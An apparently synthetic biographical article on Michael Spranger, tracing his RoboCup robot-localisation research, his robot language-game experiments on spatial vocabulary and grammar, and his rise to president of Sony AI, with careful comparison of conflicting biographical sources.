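# Michael Spranger: from research on robot language to president of Sony AI

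## Who is Michael Spranger, and how did he come to robotics?

Michael Spranger is a roboticist who trained in Berlin and Brussels and is now president of Sony AI, the artificial-intelligence research organisation of the Japanese group Sony. Sony announced Sony AI in November 2019 and set it up as a company in April 2020. Since 2023 it has been a division of Sony Research, a wholly owned subsidiary that Sony Group founded in April of that year. Spranger also holds a senior post at Sony Research and is a senior researcher at Sony Computer Science Laboratories (Sony CSL), the group's small basic-research company, with laboratories in cities including Tokyo and Paris.

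Spranger's earliest publications come from his work on robot football. From 2004 to 2006 he belonged to teams at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin that programmed robots for RoboCup, the international robot football competition. In 2008 he finished his Diplom, a German degree roughly equal to a master's, with a thesis on how robots can model their surroundings. He then worked with Sony CSL Paris and the AI laboratory of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and the university awarded him a doctorate in 2011 for research on how robots can develop language about space. After that he moved to Sony CSL in Tokyo, and later to Sony AI.

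Papers, theses and team reports cover Spranger's Berlin and Brussels years well, but the main sources for his posts at Sony are Sony itself and the biographies that event organisers print. These share whole sentences but disagree on details. Sony AI's profile page, *Michael Spranger*, credits him with more than 70 papers at leading AI conferences, while the World Economic Forum's *Michael Spranger* credits him with more than 100. The Forum's page calls him Senior Executive Director of Sony Research in the heading and Chief Operating Officer of Sony Research in the text. LEAP's *Michael Spranger*, a conference speaker page from 2025, lists him as both chief operating officer and president of Sony AI, which may combine titles from different years. Sony AI's leadership page lists him only as President.

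Two other pages are useful only as leads. The Org's *Michael Spranger*, an entry on a site that compiles organisation charts, dates his post at Sony CSL in Tokyo from December 2012, and Seoul Speakers Bureau's *Michael Spranger* lists him as starting at Sony CSL Paris as an assistant researcher. The theses confirm the two degrees that both pages list, and the preface to his 2016 book confirms the Paris connection. State Studio's *Michael Spranger*, an event biography, also places him in Tokyo but gives no starting date. The month and the job title still need to be confirmed by a Sony document. dblp's *Michael Spranger*, an entry in the standard computer-science bibliography, includes work on forensic text analysis by another researcher of the same name, which a count of his papers has to exclude.

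### Robot football in Berlin

Humboldt-Universität competed in RoboCup's four-legged league as part of the GermanTeam, a joint project with the universities of Bremen, Darmstadt and Dortmund. *RoboCup 2004*, the team's software report (Röfer, Laue and colleagues, 2004), lists Spranger in the Berlin group with Hans-Dieter Burkhard, Jan Hoffmann, Matthias Jüngel, Daniel Göhring, Martin Lötzsch and others. That summer the GermanTeam won the world title in Lisbon. It scored 41 goals in five preliminary matches, according to *Und Deutschland ist doch Fussball Weltmeister*, an article from Adlershof, the Berlin science park where the Humboldt computer scientists work. In the final it conceded a goal within seconds but beat a team from the University of Technology Sydney 5–3, according to *Vierbeinige Sony-Roboterhunde beim RoboCup erfolgreich* (2004), a notice from the German engineers' association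 VDI. Adlershof's *Robodogs* credits the Berlin team with the title again in 2005.

Spranger also co-authored the GermanTeam's papers for 2005 and 2006. In 2006 he was a co-author, with Jüngel and the roboticist Manfred Hild, of the description of a second Berlin team, which used humanoid robots. Such long author lists don't show who wrote which part of the software, so we can learn little about him individually from the trophies. The research papers have fewer authors, and one group from 2005 is worth explaining in full.

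The players were Aibos, robot dogs made by Sony. Hoffmann, Spranger and colleagues (2005) describe the conditions in *Negative Information and Proprioception in Monte Carlo Self-Localization for a 4-Legged Robots*. Two teams of four robots played on a green carpet of 6 by 4 metres, with a coloured goal at each end and four colour-coded beacons along the sides. Each Aibo had a 576 MHz processor and a camera in its head with a 55-degree field of view and a resolution of 208 by 160 pixels. The robots slipped, ran into one another and locked legs, so how far a robot had tried to walk was a poor guide to how far it had moved. They also had to watch the ball, which left little time to look at the beacons.

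### What a missing landmark reveals

The Berlin group started from Markov localisation, a standard way for a robot to work out where it is. The program assigns a probability to every pose the robot might have, a pose being a position plus a heading. The whole distribution is called the belief, written Bel. Each cycle revises it in two steps. First the program shifts the belief by the movement u that it has just commanded, and blurs it a little because movement is unreliable:

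Bel⁻(sₜ) = ∫ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁) Bel(sₜ₋₁) dsₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the pose at time t. Then the program multiplies the probability of each pose by the likelihood of getting the current observation z from that pose:

Bel(sₜ) = η p(zₜ | sₜ) Bel⁻(sₜ)

The constant η makes the probabilities add up to one. The second step normally runs only when the camera has detected a landmark. Otherwise, the program runs only the movement step and ignores the fact that the camera found no landmark.

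Hoffmann, Spranger and colleagues, in *Making Use Of What You Don't See*, a conference paper of 2005 with Göhring and Jüngel, put that fact to use. They call it negative information, and compare it to the watchdog in a Sherlock Holmes story whose silence on the night of the crime tells Holmes that the dog knew the culprit. The program behaves as if the robot had an extra sensor that fires whenever the camera fails to detect a landmark l. With z* for that event, the second step becomes:

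Bel(sₜ) = η p(z*ₗ,ₜ | sₜ, rₜ, oₜ) Bel⁻(sₜ)

The term r stands for the region the camera covers, and o stands for anything that may be blocking the view. Poses from which the landmark should be visible become less probable, which raises the probability of the others.

The paper illustrates this with a robot in a corridor with two doors; the numbers here are invented. The robot does not know where it started, moves to the right and senses a door. It could be at either door, so each has a probability of 50%. It then moves far enough to pass the right door if it came from the left one, but senses no door. Suppose the sensor detects nine doors in ten and never reports a door that isn't there. The probability of sensing no door is then 0.1 if the robot came from the left door and 1 if it came from the right. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Dividing each by their sum, 0.55,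 gives about 9% for the left door and 91% for the right. Without the negative information, each would still be 50%.

The result depends on how often the sensor misses a door. If people often stand in front of the doors, so that the sensor detects only half of them, the same silence leaves probabilities of 33% and 67%. A program that overestimated its sensor's reliability would soon discard the true position. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore spent much of their effort on cases in which an Aibo could fail to see a beacon that was there. The program calculates the camera's field of view from the angles of the head joints. It also scans each image in vertical lines for green carpet and white markings, which show where the view is clear. The absence of an expected beacon counts against a pose only if the beacon should have appeared in a clear area.

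Each Aibo kept 100 "particles", or weighted guesses at its pose, because it could not store a probability for every pose on the field. A particle's weight was the product of the likelihoods for all the landmarks the camera detected and all those it should have detected but did not. Particles with low weights gradually dropped out.

For the main experiment the group put a real Aibo in a spot chosen to be awkward, facing outwards, with the starting belief spread evenly over the whole field. The robot stood still and swept its head 45 degrees to either side. Only one beacon was visible in that arc, and the program used only its direction, because distance estimates were too error-prone. One direction is enough to work out a heading for each possible position, but not to tell which position is right, so ordinary localisation failed. When the group reran the recorded data with 2,000 particles,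 the positions stayed evenly spread. With negative information, the program ruled out most of the field because the robot had not seen the other beacons, and after about ten seconds the estimate was on average within 25 cm along each axis and 20 degrees of the true pose.

The group also measured the entropy of the belief, H = −Σ Bel(s) log Bel(s), which is zero when all the probability is on one pose and highest when it is spread evenly. In the corridor example, detecting nothing lowers the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.44. On the Aibo, entropy began to fall before the camera had found any landmark. When the program could also use the white field lines, ordinary localisation succeeded too, but more slowly than with negative information added. The experimenters also picked up a robot that had already worked out its position and put it down elsewhere. Ordinary localisation recovered once the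 robot had seen three landmarks in succession. When the robot was not certain to see three, only the version with negative information recovered reliably.

The demonstration is convincing, but the measurement is rough. The researchers chose the spot because it was difficult, and they give an average without saying how many runs it covers. *Exploiting the Unexpected* (Hoffmann, Spranger and colleagues, 2006), the version for the RoboCup proceedings, puts the same result at five to ten seconds and 35 cm, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the contrast between failure and success in the same spot. Engineers who track moving objects already made use of missed detections, and a RoboCup paper had applied the idea to finding the ball, but the four Berlin researchers knew of no published study of it for Markov localisation. In 2008 Peter Stone's group at the University of Texas at Austin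 extended their method to make it more robust. Sony AI has since appointed Stone its chief scientist.

*Exploiting the Unexpected* applies similar reasoning to the robot's legs. An Aibo has no touch sensors, so the program compares the joint angles it commanded with the angles the joints actually reach, and treats a large mismatch as a collision. It then moves each particle by only a random fraction of the intended step, shifts it randomly by up to 40 mm along each axis, and turns it by up to half a radian (about 29 degrees). This spreads out the estimate of the robot's position and heading, which are less certain when the robot may be stuck against an opponent.

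### From the pitch to a shared scene

In robot football, the programmers supply a map of the pitch, and the program has to work out where the robot is on it. Spranger's 2008 diploma thesis, *World Models for Grounded Language Games*, belongs to work on a different problem, in which the program has to find out which objects surround the robot and where they are relative to the robot. The program keeps an up-to-date list of these objects and their positions, called a world model.

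Spranger summarises the system in *The evolution of grounded spatial language* (2016), the book that grew out of his doctorate, and refers to the thesis for the details. The program first picks out regions of the camera image that differ from the background. It then follows each region from one image to the next and determines which regions belong to the same physical object, a task that roboticists call anchoring. It does this with Kalman filters, which combine a prediction of where an object should be with a noisy new measurement. The football software that Röfer and colleagues describe already used such filters to follow the ball. Finally, the program combines the image with readings from the robot's joints to estimate each object's position, orientation, size and colour.

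Spranger's football and language research shared people as well as many techniques. His first joint papers with Luc Steels, the AI researcher behind the language experiments in Paris and Brussels, date from 2008, the year of the thesis. Lötzsch, his team-mate from 2004, took a similar route, and the title page of his Humboldt dissertation, *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots* (Loetzsch, 2014), names both Burkhard and Steels as examiners. *A Perceptual System for Language Game Experiments*, by Steels, Loetzsch and Spranger, describes a vision system that can build world models without knowing beforehand what objects it may meet. Spranger also kept working with Hild, on posture recognition and control software for humanoid robots. The papers don't explain why he turned from football to language.

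One world model in Spranger's book lists a block at x = 1454.74, y = 248.72 and another at x = 285.0, y = 549.02, measured from a point between the robot's feet. By Pythagoras, the first is about 1,476 units away and the second about 619. A program can tie the word "near" to a calculation on these coordinates, which will pick out the second block. Tying words or symbols to what a robot senses and does in this way is called grounding. It connects "near" to a particular block on the floor, whereas a program that handles only text can connect the word only to other words.

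A second robot looking at the same blocks has a different list. Its program labels them differently, and its coordinates differ because it stands somewhere else. It couldn't tell which block the first robot meant by an internal label such as "obj-266". To draw its partner's attention to a block, the first robot needs a word that both can apply from where they stand. In his doctoral research, Spranger studied how a group of robots could come to share such words.

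## What did his research on robot language find?

Spranger found that robots with no words in common can develop a shared vocabulary for space by playing a simple game thousands of times. They do better when they can also use extra words or grammar to mark how they are looking at the scene. He had to supply much in advance, including a vision system, the rules of the game and procedures for inventing words, and this limits what we can learn about human language from the results.

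Spranger did this work under Luc Steels, who had founded the AI laboratory in Brussels. In the preface to his 2016 book, which is free to read from Language Science Press, Spranger thanks Steels for ideas and for the research environment but doesn't call him his supervisor. However, *PHD Students & Postdoctoral Fellows*, a page about Steels from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, lists Spranger among the 33 people who wrote doctoral theses under Steels's direction. *Open-Ended Semantics Co-Evolving with Spatial Language*, a 2010 conference paper by Spranger, Pauw and Loetzsch, gives Sony CSL Paris as Spranger's address. This suggests he was working there a year before he received his doctorate, but an address doesn't prove employment, and in the preface he thanks both laboratories without naming an employer.

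Steels thinks of a language as something its users keep rebuilding. As Spranger describes the theory, speakers introduce new words and new uses for old ones, and the ones that help people understand each other tend to survive. The process resembles natural selection but is cultural rather than genetic. Steels's group had already begun to apply the idea to spatial language. In *Typological and Computational Investigations of Spatial Perspective* (2008), Loetzsch, van Trijp and Steels compared how languages handle viewpoint and looked for mental mechanisms that could explain the variety.

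To test such ideas on robots, the group needed a way to represent what a phrase means. Spranger helped develop Incremental Recruitment Language with Steels, Martin Loetzsch and Simon Pauw. This software represents a meaning as a small program for the hearer to run. For "the red block", the program scores each object in view for how closely it resembles a block, multiplies that by a score for redness and returns the object with the highest result. A second piece of software, Fluid Construction Grammar, turns these programs into words and back.

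### One round of the game

A language game is a repeated, scripted exchange in which two agents try to communicate about their shared surroundings and adjust their language after success or failure. Each agent is the software that controls a robot. Each round, the computer draws two agents at random from the population and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer. Both view the same scene. The speaker picks an object, searches for a description that fits it better than anything else in view, and puts the description into words. The hearer works out which object fits the words best and points to it, or shakes its head if it finds none. If the hearer points to the right object, the speaker nods. Otherwise the speaker points to the object it meant so that the hearer can learn.

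Software agents played most of these games, using recordings from the robots. Spranger recorded more than 800 scenes, each as two robots saw it, so that he could repeat and vary the experiments. The agents passed words directly from one program to the other, without speech, and "pointed" by sending coordinates, which the receiving agent adjusted for its own position and heading.

One of the book's examples returns to the scene with the block "obj-266", which the speaker describes as *der Block vor der Kiste*, "the block in front of the box". "In front" could mean on the box's own front side, in front as the hearer sees it, or in front as the speaker sees it, and each reading leads to a different block. The hearer scores the readings by how clearly each one singles out its block, and gets 0.26 for the box's own front, 0.08 for the hearer's viewpoint and 0.51 for the speaker's. It chooses the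 speaker's viewpoint, which leads to the block it labels "obj-253". This is the same block as the speaker's "obj-266", so the game succeeds.

That hearer already had German. A learner that hears *links* ("left") for the first time can't interpret it, so it waits for the speaker to point, then stores the word together with the direction of the object. Every later use adds another example, and the learner averages the directions:

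a꜀ = atan2( (1/|S|) Σ sin aₛ , (1/|S|) Σ cos aₛ )

Here S is the set of examples, aₛ is the direction of each one, and a꜀ is the learner's current idea of "left". The formula uses sines and cosines because angles wrap around. It averages 350 and 10 degrees to 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 180, the opposite direction.

Spranger and Steels, in *Co-Acquisition of Syntax and Semantics* (2015), define how well an object o fits the category c as:

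sim(o, c) = exp( −|aₒ − a꜀| / 2σ꜀ )

The width σ determines how quickly the fit decreases as the object moves away from the central direction. As an invented example, suppose a learner has seen "left" used for objects at 80 and 100 degrees, an average of 90. Two new objects are at 100 and 150 degrees. With a width of 0.4 radians, the first scores 0.80 and the second 0.27, so "left" refers to the first. With a width of only 0.1, the scores are 0.42 and 0.005. Learners start with a narrow category like this and adjust it to the spread of the examples they meet.

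Each agent also keeps a score for every link between a word and a category. A successful game raises the score, a failure lowers it, and the agent deletes any link whose score falls to zero. When two words are linked to the same category, success with one also lowers the score of the other. Over many games, these adjustments move the agents towards using the same words, even though no agent surveys the whole population.

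### How words and categories form

In the first experiments, an agent with German words taught one that had none. Spranger ran 25 such pairs for 250 games each. The learners learned the four words for left, right, front and back in about 25 games, and their success rate approached the 98% that two fluent agents reach on the same scenes.

The learners managed this without copying the tutor's meanings exactly. The tutor's ideal distance for "far" was 2,000 millimetres, but no object in the recordings was more than about 1,500 millimetres away. The learners therefore settled on a shorter distance, and learner and tutor still understood each other.

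Learning went less well when the tutor used both left-and-right words and compass words. Both kinds depend on an angle, and pointing to a single object doesn't show whether the tutor measured the angle from a robot's heading or from a fixed direction in the room. Some learners stored *westlich* ("west") as a left-and-right word, and success levelled off at about 80%. Spranger solved the problem by giving all the agents a built-in preference for using a compass direction wherever the scene had one.

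He then removed the tutor. Typically ten agents started with no categories or words and played 10,000 games, and he repeated each experiment 25 times. A speaker that couldn't distinguish its object invented a category for it and a word to go with it. The populations reached a high rate of success, though some agents needed only three direction categories, where German has four. Separate populations working on the same scenes developed similar categories (0.749 on a scale where 1 means identical) but entirely different words for them. Agents developed many more categories when scenes had about five objects instead of two. Increasing the population to as many as 100 agents made little difference once Spranger accounted for the number of games per agent.

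These results suggest that what the agents need to tell apart strongly affects which distinctions end up in their language. But Spranger determined the type of category through the procedures he gave them. Agents with procedures for directions developed direction words, and agents with procedures for distances developed distance words.

### How ways of describing a scene compete

A conceptualisation strategy is a way of dividing up a scene to describe it, such as by distance or by left and right, and includes the choice of where to measure from. Languages differ greatly in the strategies they use. In *Evolutionary Semantics*, a talk in Brussels, Spranger (2013) gave the example of Tzeltal, a Mayan language whose speakers locate objects with terms such as "uphill" and "downhill" and have no equivalent of "left" and "right". He argued from such differences that meaning evolves along with the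 words that express it.

In the book, Spranger let ten agents choose between measuring directions from a box, from the speaker and from the hearer. They could say only one word at a time, so a hearer had to guess which strategy the speaker was using. Each agent gave every strategy a starting score of 0.5, raised the score after a success, and lowered it after a failure or when the agent used another strategy. It multiplied this score by how clearly the strategy picked out the object, so it could choose a strategy with a good record over one that suited the current scene slightly better. Within 10,000 games the populations could settle on a single strategy, which could be any of the three depending on the set of scenes.

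The robots could fail to agree on what a word meant. A hearer could learn a word under the wrong strategy and still find the right object more than half the time, especially with few objects to choose from. The scoring system rewarded success more than it punished failure, so such misunderstandings could last.

In a second contest, Spranger compared using the box's own front as a reference with using a fixed direction in the room. Half the scenes allowed both strategies. When the other half allowed only the fixed direction, all 25 populations chose it. When he divided the other half equally between the two strategies, both remained in use and success fell to about 80%, because different agents attached the same word to different strategies.

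The least lifelike result came when he added a third option, the relative strategy, in which an agent describes positions from an observer's viewpoint. It works in any scene that has a landmark, and it won completely in every condition he tried, with 100% success. Real languages are different. Tzeltal speakers don't use it, and Spranger cites evidence that English speakers often prefer to use an object's own front and back. He suggests that taking a viewpoint takes mental effort, which he left out of the model because he would have had to make up a number for it. That was sensible, but it means the model can't yet explain why languages use different strategies.

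### What landmarks and grammar add

Agents that can name their landmark don't have to agree on a single strategy. In the next experiments, a speaker could add a word for the box, itself or the hearer. For example, it could say "rexute calipo", in either order, to mean "left of me". To help such words develop, Spranger let the agents talk about the robots and the box as well as the blocks. The populations needed three extra words, one for each landmark. They communicated more successfully than populations that had to settle on one strategy, and the advantage grew as the scenes became more complex. Spranger warns that the size of the advantage depends on the model's settings.

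Separate words still leave some phrases ambiguous. "The left block" and "left of the block" use almost the same words, but the hearer has to choose among blocks in the first and use a block as a landmark in the second. To measure how much grammar mattered, Spranger removed it from his model of German. Agents that used the bare words still found the right object in well over 70% of games, and in almost 90% when there was no box in the scene. But they had to consider more than six readings of an average phrase, compared with just over one with grammar. They recovered the speaker's intended meaning in about 80% of games, compared with all games with grammar.

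Grammar helped the robots communicate, though less than one might expect, because a hearer that could see the scene could often guess what the speaker meant. Grammar helped most in crowded scenes and when the two robots had different viewpoints.

Spranger then asked whether agents could develop such grammar themselves. Before speaking, each agent interpreted its own phrase. If the phrase could refer to more than one object, the agent invented a marker, such as "bo", to indicate the strategy it was using. The agents started with four strategies and with words for four spatial relations, three kinds of object and "the". Within 2,000 games they had developed four markers, and success rose to nearly 100%. Spranger and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2010, with populations of ten agents reaching 100% success within 5,000 games. *Emergent functional grammar for space*, by Spranger and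 Steels, describes the starting point of related experiments as a "pidgin German" without grammar.

The "grammar" in these experiments is a small part of what linguists mean by the word. The agents didn't develop word order, case endings or agreement, and Spranger calls his notion of grammar weak. But the experiments show how ambiguity can give speakers a reason to add a marker, and how the marker can then spread.

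### From Paris to Tokyo

By 2015 Spranger's papers listed his address as Sony CSL in Tokyo, and Steels had moved to Barcelona. In their 2015 paper, they returned to the tutor and learner, this time with English phrases as long as "the block left of the box from your perspective". They used more than 1,000 recorded scenes with up to 15 objects.

The learner first stores whole phrases. After storing "the box" and "the ball", it compares them, finds that they differ in one word and one piece of meaning, and derives a pattern, "the X", along with separate entries for "box" and "ball". The pattern then competes with the stored phrases and gradually replaces them. By repeating this step on longer phrases, the learner learns more general patterns and can use phrases it has never encountered.

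In the main test, the learner already had the categories and the programs that represent meanings, and had to learn only the words and grammar. The tutor used 546 different phrases. Over 100 runs, average success reached about 80% after roughly 350 games, when the learner had heard about 120 phrases. The tutor started with easy scenes and made them harder, so the 80% partly reflects the choice of scenes and is not a score on a fixed test.

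Spranger and Steels then had the learner acquire the categories and the meaning programs as well. It learned the 25 concepts it needed and built useful programs, but it also kept many it never used. They call the learned system "quite messy" and leave better forgetting to future work. They had also built in a preference for categories that use either distance or angle but not both, and they hoped learners would eventually discover this preference for themselves.

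Spranger also applied the approach beyond spatial words. He worked with Pauw on words such as "all" and "some", and with Katrien Beuls, another of Steels's doctoral students, on Russian verbs. He co-wrote a description of the humanoid robot Myon with Manfred Hild for a 2012 book on language and robots that Hild and Steels edited.

He also turned the research into an art installation, *Das Fremde* (roughly "the foreign"), which he created with Stéphane Noël. In it, a "tribe" of robots invents its own language and culture as the public watches. Visitors influence what develops, according to Sony CSL's project page. The two creators wanted people to encounter an unfamiliar culture that humans had nevertheless made. The installation draws on the language experiments but is not an experiment itself, since nobody controls what the visitors do.

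### What robots can show about human language

A sceptic could fairly object that the agents had most of what they needed before the first game, which makes it less surprising that something resembling language appeared. They took turns, followed the same script and never misheard a word or misread a gesture. A separate computer program checked that both robots could see the same objects. The agents also had procedures for inventing a category or a word whenever one was missing.

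Spranger is open about these assumptions and defends them. He treats shared attention, turn-taking and pointing as preconditions for language, and studies what can develop once they exist. He also argues that building a working robot forces a researcher to be exact about how seeing, meaning and grammar fit together, which a purely verbal theory can leave vague. If there is a gap between them, the robot will fail to communicate. His grammar experiments show, in his words, "less how a particular grammatical system evolves, but what the necessary conditions" for grammar are, and he doesn't claim that they retrace history.

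Calling the mechanisms necessary goes too far, because a successful experiment shows only that a set of mechanisms is sufficient. To show that one of them is necessary, Spranger would have to remove it, see the agents fail and rule out substitutes. He came closest with grammar, which he removed to measure how much worse the agents did, so his account of what grammar is for is the best-supported part of the work. He didn't do the same for pointing or shared attention.

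The experiments also never took a single population of agents from having no words to having grammar. The agents that developed grammatical markers began with a fixed vocabulary that Spranger supplied. Human languages often make new spatial words from old ones, but most of Spranger's agents had no older words to reuse. In Zapotec, a language of Mexico, for example, terms for body parts seem to have become words for location. Spranger names both limitations as future work.

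Sony CSL claims more broadly that these studies have shown in detail how bodies, ways of seeing a scene and social surroundings drive the development of language. That claim is reasonable for the robots' languages, but applying it to human languages would also require evidence from people. Spranger has since written with the language researcher Jonas Nölle about combining such models with experiments.

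## How did he become president of Sony AI, and what does he do there?

Spranger was chief operating officer of Sony AI by December 2020 and its president by March 2024. Sony seems not to have announced either appointment publicly, so these dates come from his job titles in releases, articles and event programmes of the time. He now runs an organisation that has offices in Barcelona, Boston, Mumbai, Tokyo and Zurich and published 87 papers in 2025, according to Sony AI (2025).

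### Tokyo before Sony AI

The Org gives a single date, December 2012, for his two titles at Sony CSL in Tokyo, senior researcher and senior program manager in machine intelligence, so he may have gained one of them later. Some of his work there was commercial. Sony CSL credits him with AI services for contact centres, released in 2020, in a timeline of its history. The Org and Seoul Speakers Bureau list him as research co-director at ICSL, which they link to Bellsystem24, a Japanese company that runs contact centres. The services may have come out of that partnership, but Sony CSL doesn't name a partner in the timeline.

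Seoul Speakers Bureau also lists him, without dates, as a senior research scientist at the AI Collaboration Office of Sony Corporation, as the parent company was then called. No Sony document confirms this, but Sony AI's *Meet the Team #1* (2021) describes the office as the body that "would become Sony AI the following year". The description appears in a short biography of Guillem Torrente, a robotics engineer who interned there for six months, apparently in 2019, working on machine learning for recipes. Cooking was one of Sony AI's first three main projects. If Spranger did work at the office, he was already in the unit that became Sony AI.

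### How far "founder" fits

Sony announced Sony AI in Tokyo on 20 November 2019 (19 November in the United States) as an internal organisation of Sony Corporation. It became a separate company on 1 April 2020, so some accounts date it to 2019 and others to 2020.

In the announcement, Sony AI (2019) named Hiroaki Kitano, the president of Sony CSL, as head of the organisation worldwide and Peter Stone as head of its American site. Spranger's name doesn't appear. All three had a background in robot football: Kitano co-founded RoboCup in the 1990s, Stone was president of the RoboCup Federation in 2019, and Spranger had competed as a student. There is no evidence that this shared background helped Spranger get the job.

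Spranger had a senior post within nine months of the company's start. When Sony AI (2020) launched its cooking project on 15 December 2020, its release quoted Kitano as chief executive and Spranger as chief operating officer. Spranger may have held that post since April, but the release doesn't give a starting date. The project aimed to build an app that suggests recipes and a robot that helps chefs, and the staff had already interviewed 18 chefs and food experts. Kitano spoke about the project's purpose, while Spranger said Sony AI would work with chefs, universities and companies because Sony had no experience in the field.

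In Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), an article about the organisation's table-tennis robot, Spranger recalls of 2020, "There was nobody. There was no office." He says the first person he recruited for the project was Peter Dürr, now its lead engineer. His account describes that project, not the whole organisation. Pete Wurman, who led the work on a racing program called Gran Turismo Sophy, remembers starting with a team of a dozen in Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). Kenta Kawamoto, a researcher in Sony's R&D centre, had been using the game Gran Turismo for AI experiments since about 2016. So Sony AI inherited some of its work, and Spranger helped start at least one project from nothing. Both articles are promotional and look back over several years, but the claim about Dürr's recruitment is specific, and Dürr himself appears in the article that makes it.

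Kitano has a stronger claim than Spranger to be called the founder of Sony AI. He writes in Sony AI's *A Place for Grand Challenges* (2021) that he established it, and Sony's 2019 announcement supports him. Spranger can fairly be called a "founding executive", since he belonged to the early management, hired staff in the first year and helped choose or start some of the first projects.

### When he became president

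The games news site GamesBeat interviewed Spranger as chief operating officer for *The breakthrough AI racing agent GT Sophy debuts for Gran Turismo 7* in February 2023, when Sony released the racing program to players of the game. By March 2024, the programme of SXSW, a technology and arts festival in Texas, listed him as president of Sony AI and senior executive director of Sony Research. He must have become president in the 13 months between those dates.

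Two later sources seem to point to other dates. A lecture notice of 29 April 2024, Weissensee Academy of Art Berlin's *Jitsi Bitsi Spider#33* (2024), still calls him chief operating officer, but its wording closely matches a biography Sony AI printed in 2021, so the organisers probably copied an old text. Sony AI's 2026 article on the racing program calls him president when quoting a remark he made in February 2022, but that was his title when the article came out and doesn't show that he was president in 2022.

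Sony reorganised its research during those 13 months. On 3 April 2023 it announced a new subsidiary, Sony Research, to work on sensing, AI and virtual spaces, a plan it had outlined at a briefing the previous December. Sony AI became part of the new company, which was headed by Kitano, by then the group's chief technology officer. Sony AI's *Sony Establishes Sony Research to Undertake Unprecedented Disruptive Research* (2023) doesn't mention Spranger or name a new head for Sony AI. Kitano's move to the parent company would have been a natural time to promote Spranger, his deputy, but this is a guess. The evidence shows only that Spranger was president by March 2024.

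The Org also lists Spranger as a Distinguished Engineer at Sony since April 2022. This seems to be a rank for senior technical staff that he holds alongside his other posts. Seoul Speakers Bureau gives the title without a date, and Sony AI's profile of him leaves it out.

### The people around him

In Spranger's first years in management, Kitano headed Sony AI, Sony Research and Sony CSL, which put him above Spranger in every part of Spranger's work, but this is no longer the case. Kitano's term as the group's chief technology officer ended in March 2025, according to Sony CSL's *Hiroaki Kitano*. He is now Chief Technology Fellow at Sony Group and is still president of Sony CSL, where Spranger remains a senior researcher.

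Tsuyoshi Kodera is now president of Sony Research. SIGGRAPH Asia's *Hiroaki Kitano*, a conference biography from 2024, lists Kitano as president, as does an older version of Sony Research's website. By June 2026 the site (Sony Research, *Pioneering the Future of Creation*) listed Kodera. Kodera rose through the business side of Sony and once ran its PlayStation company. In January 2025 Sony named him the officer in charge of its digital and technology platform (Sony, 2025), and according to a biography from Recruit Holdings, a Japanese staffing group, he became responsible for research and technology strategy that year. He may have taken over Sony Research at the same time. Spranger is second on the site's list, so he presumably reports to Kodera, who doesn't have Kitano's background in AI research.

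On 30 July 2024, Sony AI appointed Stone and Wurman as deputy presidents under Spranger. Stone also became chief scientist, responsible for guiding key projects and mentoring researchers, and kept his professorship in Texas. Wurman had co-founded Kiva Systems, a warehouse robot maker that Amazon bought in 2012. Both men were to help set Sony AI's technical direction and project goals. Spranger could therefore leave much of the scientific leadership to them, although no published job description shows how the three divide the work.

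Some titles on the two organisations' websites have changed since then. By May 2026 Sony AI's leadership page listed Stone only as chief scientist, perhaps just to keep the list short. Sony Research lists Wurman as its deputy president, but an older version of its site listed him as an executive director. Spranger's posts have stayed the same. SXSW London's *From Prediction to Play* (2026) billed him as president of Sony AI for a talk on 3 June, and Sony AI used the same title on 1 July.

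### What the job covers

Sony AI organises its research around what it calls flagship projects. In 2019 these were gaming, imaging and sensing, and gastronomy. Spranger listed AI ethics as a fourth in Sony AI's *Unveiling Gran Turismo Sophy™* (February 2022). By July 2024 Sony AI listed six, having added scientific discovery, robotics and tools for creators to gaming, imaging and ethics. Gastronomy, which Spranger had helped launch as chief operating officer, was no longer on the list, and Sony AI doesn't explain why.

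The leaders of Sony AI write that they give their research teams "complete autonomy". That is hard to reconcile with Sony AI's overview of its work, which describes its largest projects as strategically important, often run with Sony's business units and meant to serve major business objectives. Researchers may well be free to choose their methods, but someone has to choose the research areas and negotiate with the game studios, sensor makers and music companies. That appears to be a large part of Spranger's work. The racing program, for instance, depended on the game's studio and the PlayStation company's cloud computers.

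Spranger gave his fullest description of the job in October 2021, when he was still chief operating officer. *Sony AI Values and Why They are Important* (Spranger, 2021) sets out three values: diversity, transparency and social good. He treats diversity mainly as a matter of hiring. Sony AI had recruited people from five continents in its first year, and he wanted more people from the arts, social sciences and philosophy. He mentions that he studied philosophy, archaeology and psychology himself on his way into AI.

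He also argues that bias in AI comes from "missing voices", meaning that the people who design the algorithms, business processes and organisations are too much alike. He rejects the common view that training data are to blame when some pedestrian detectors work less well on people with darker skin, or some hiring tools favour men. He has a point, since a more varied team might notice sooner that a dataset leaves people out. But the data still have to change before the system improves, and a varied team can also train a system on poor data. Sony AI later released a set of images for measuring such bias, which partly addresses the problem through data.

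By transparency he means, first, that users should be able to understand why a system makes a suggestion. A chef who gets an unusual pairing of ingredients, for example, needs to know the reason in order to build a dish around it and explain it to guests. He also means that Sony AI should publish its research often, so that outsiders can discuss the risks while the technology is still in development. The number of papers it publishes fits that promise, though papers reveal little about how a company decides what to build or sell. The post is good evidence of how he saw the job in 2021, but it contains no targets or figures for any of the three values, so it is weak evidence of what he achieved.

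According to his official profile, Spranger is "actively contributing" to Sony's overall AI ethics strategy, a phrase that has stayed in his biographies since 2021. Alice Xiang, whom Sony AI described in December 2025 as Sony's global head of AI ethics, leads that work across the group. She is also a lead research scientist at Sony AI, which Spranger heads.

Seoul Speakers Bureau gives Spranger the broadest role, claiming that he oversees AI and research strategy operations for the entire Sony Group. Kodera is responsible for research and technology strategy across the group, so this is at best a loose description of Spranger's post at Sony Research.

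Biographies describe that post as either senior executive director or chief operating officer. He may hold both titles, one as a rank and the other as a function, but the company's own website lists only senior executive director.

Spranger's biographies credit him with either "more than 70" or "more than 100" papers, and the lower figure is probably out of date. It already appeared in the biography under his October 2021 post. Sony AI's profile still gives it, although the same page lists papers he has co-written since then, including two from 2025. SXSW was using "more than 100" by March 2024. Neither Sony AI's nor SXSW's biography includes a full list of his papers, so the higher figure remains Sony's or Spranger's own count.

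## What other research has he co-written or led?

Spranger's later research covers medical texts, logic, a racing program and a table-tennis robot. The last two are the best known, but their *Nature* papers have 27 and 49 authors, so the papers with fewer authors are better evidence of his own research.

### Finding connections in medical papers

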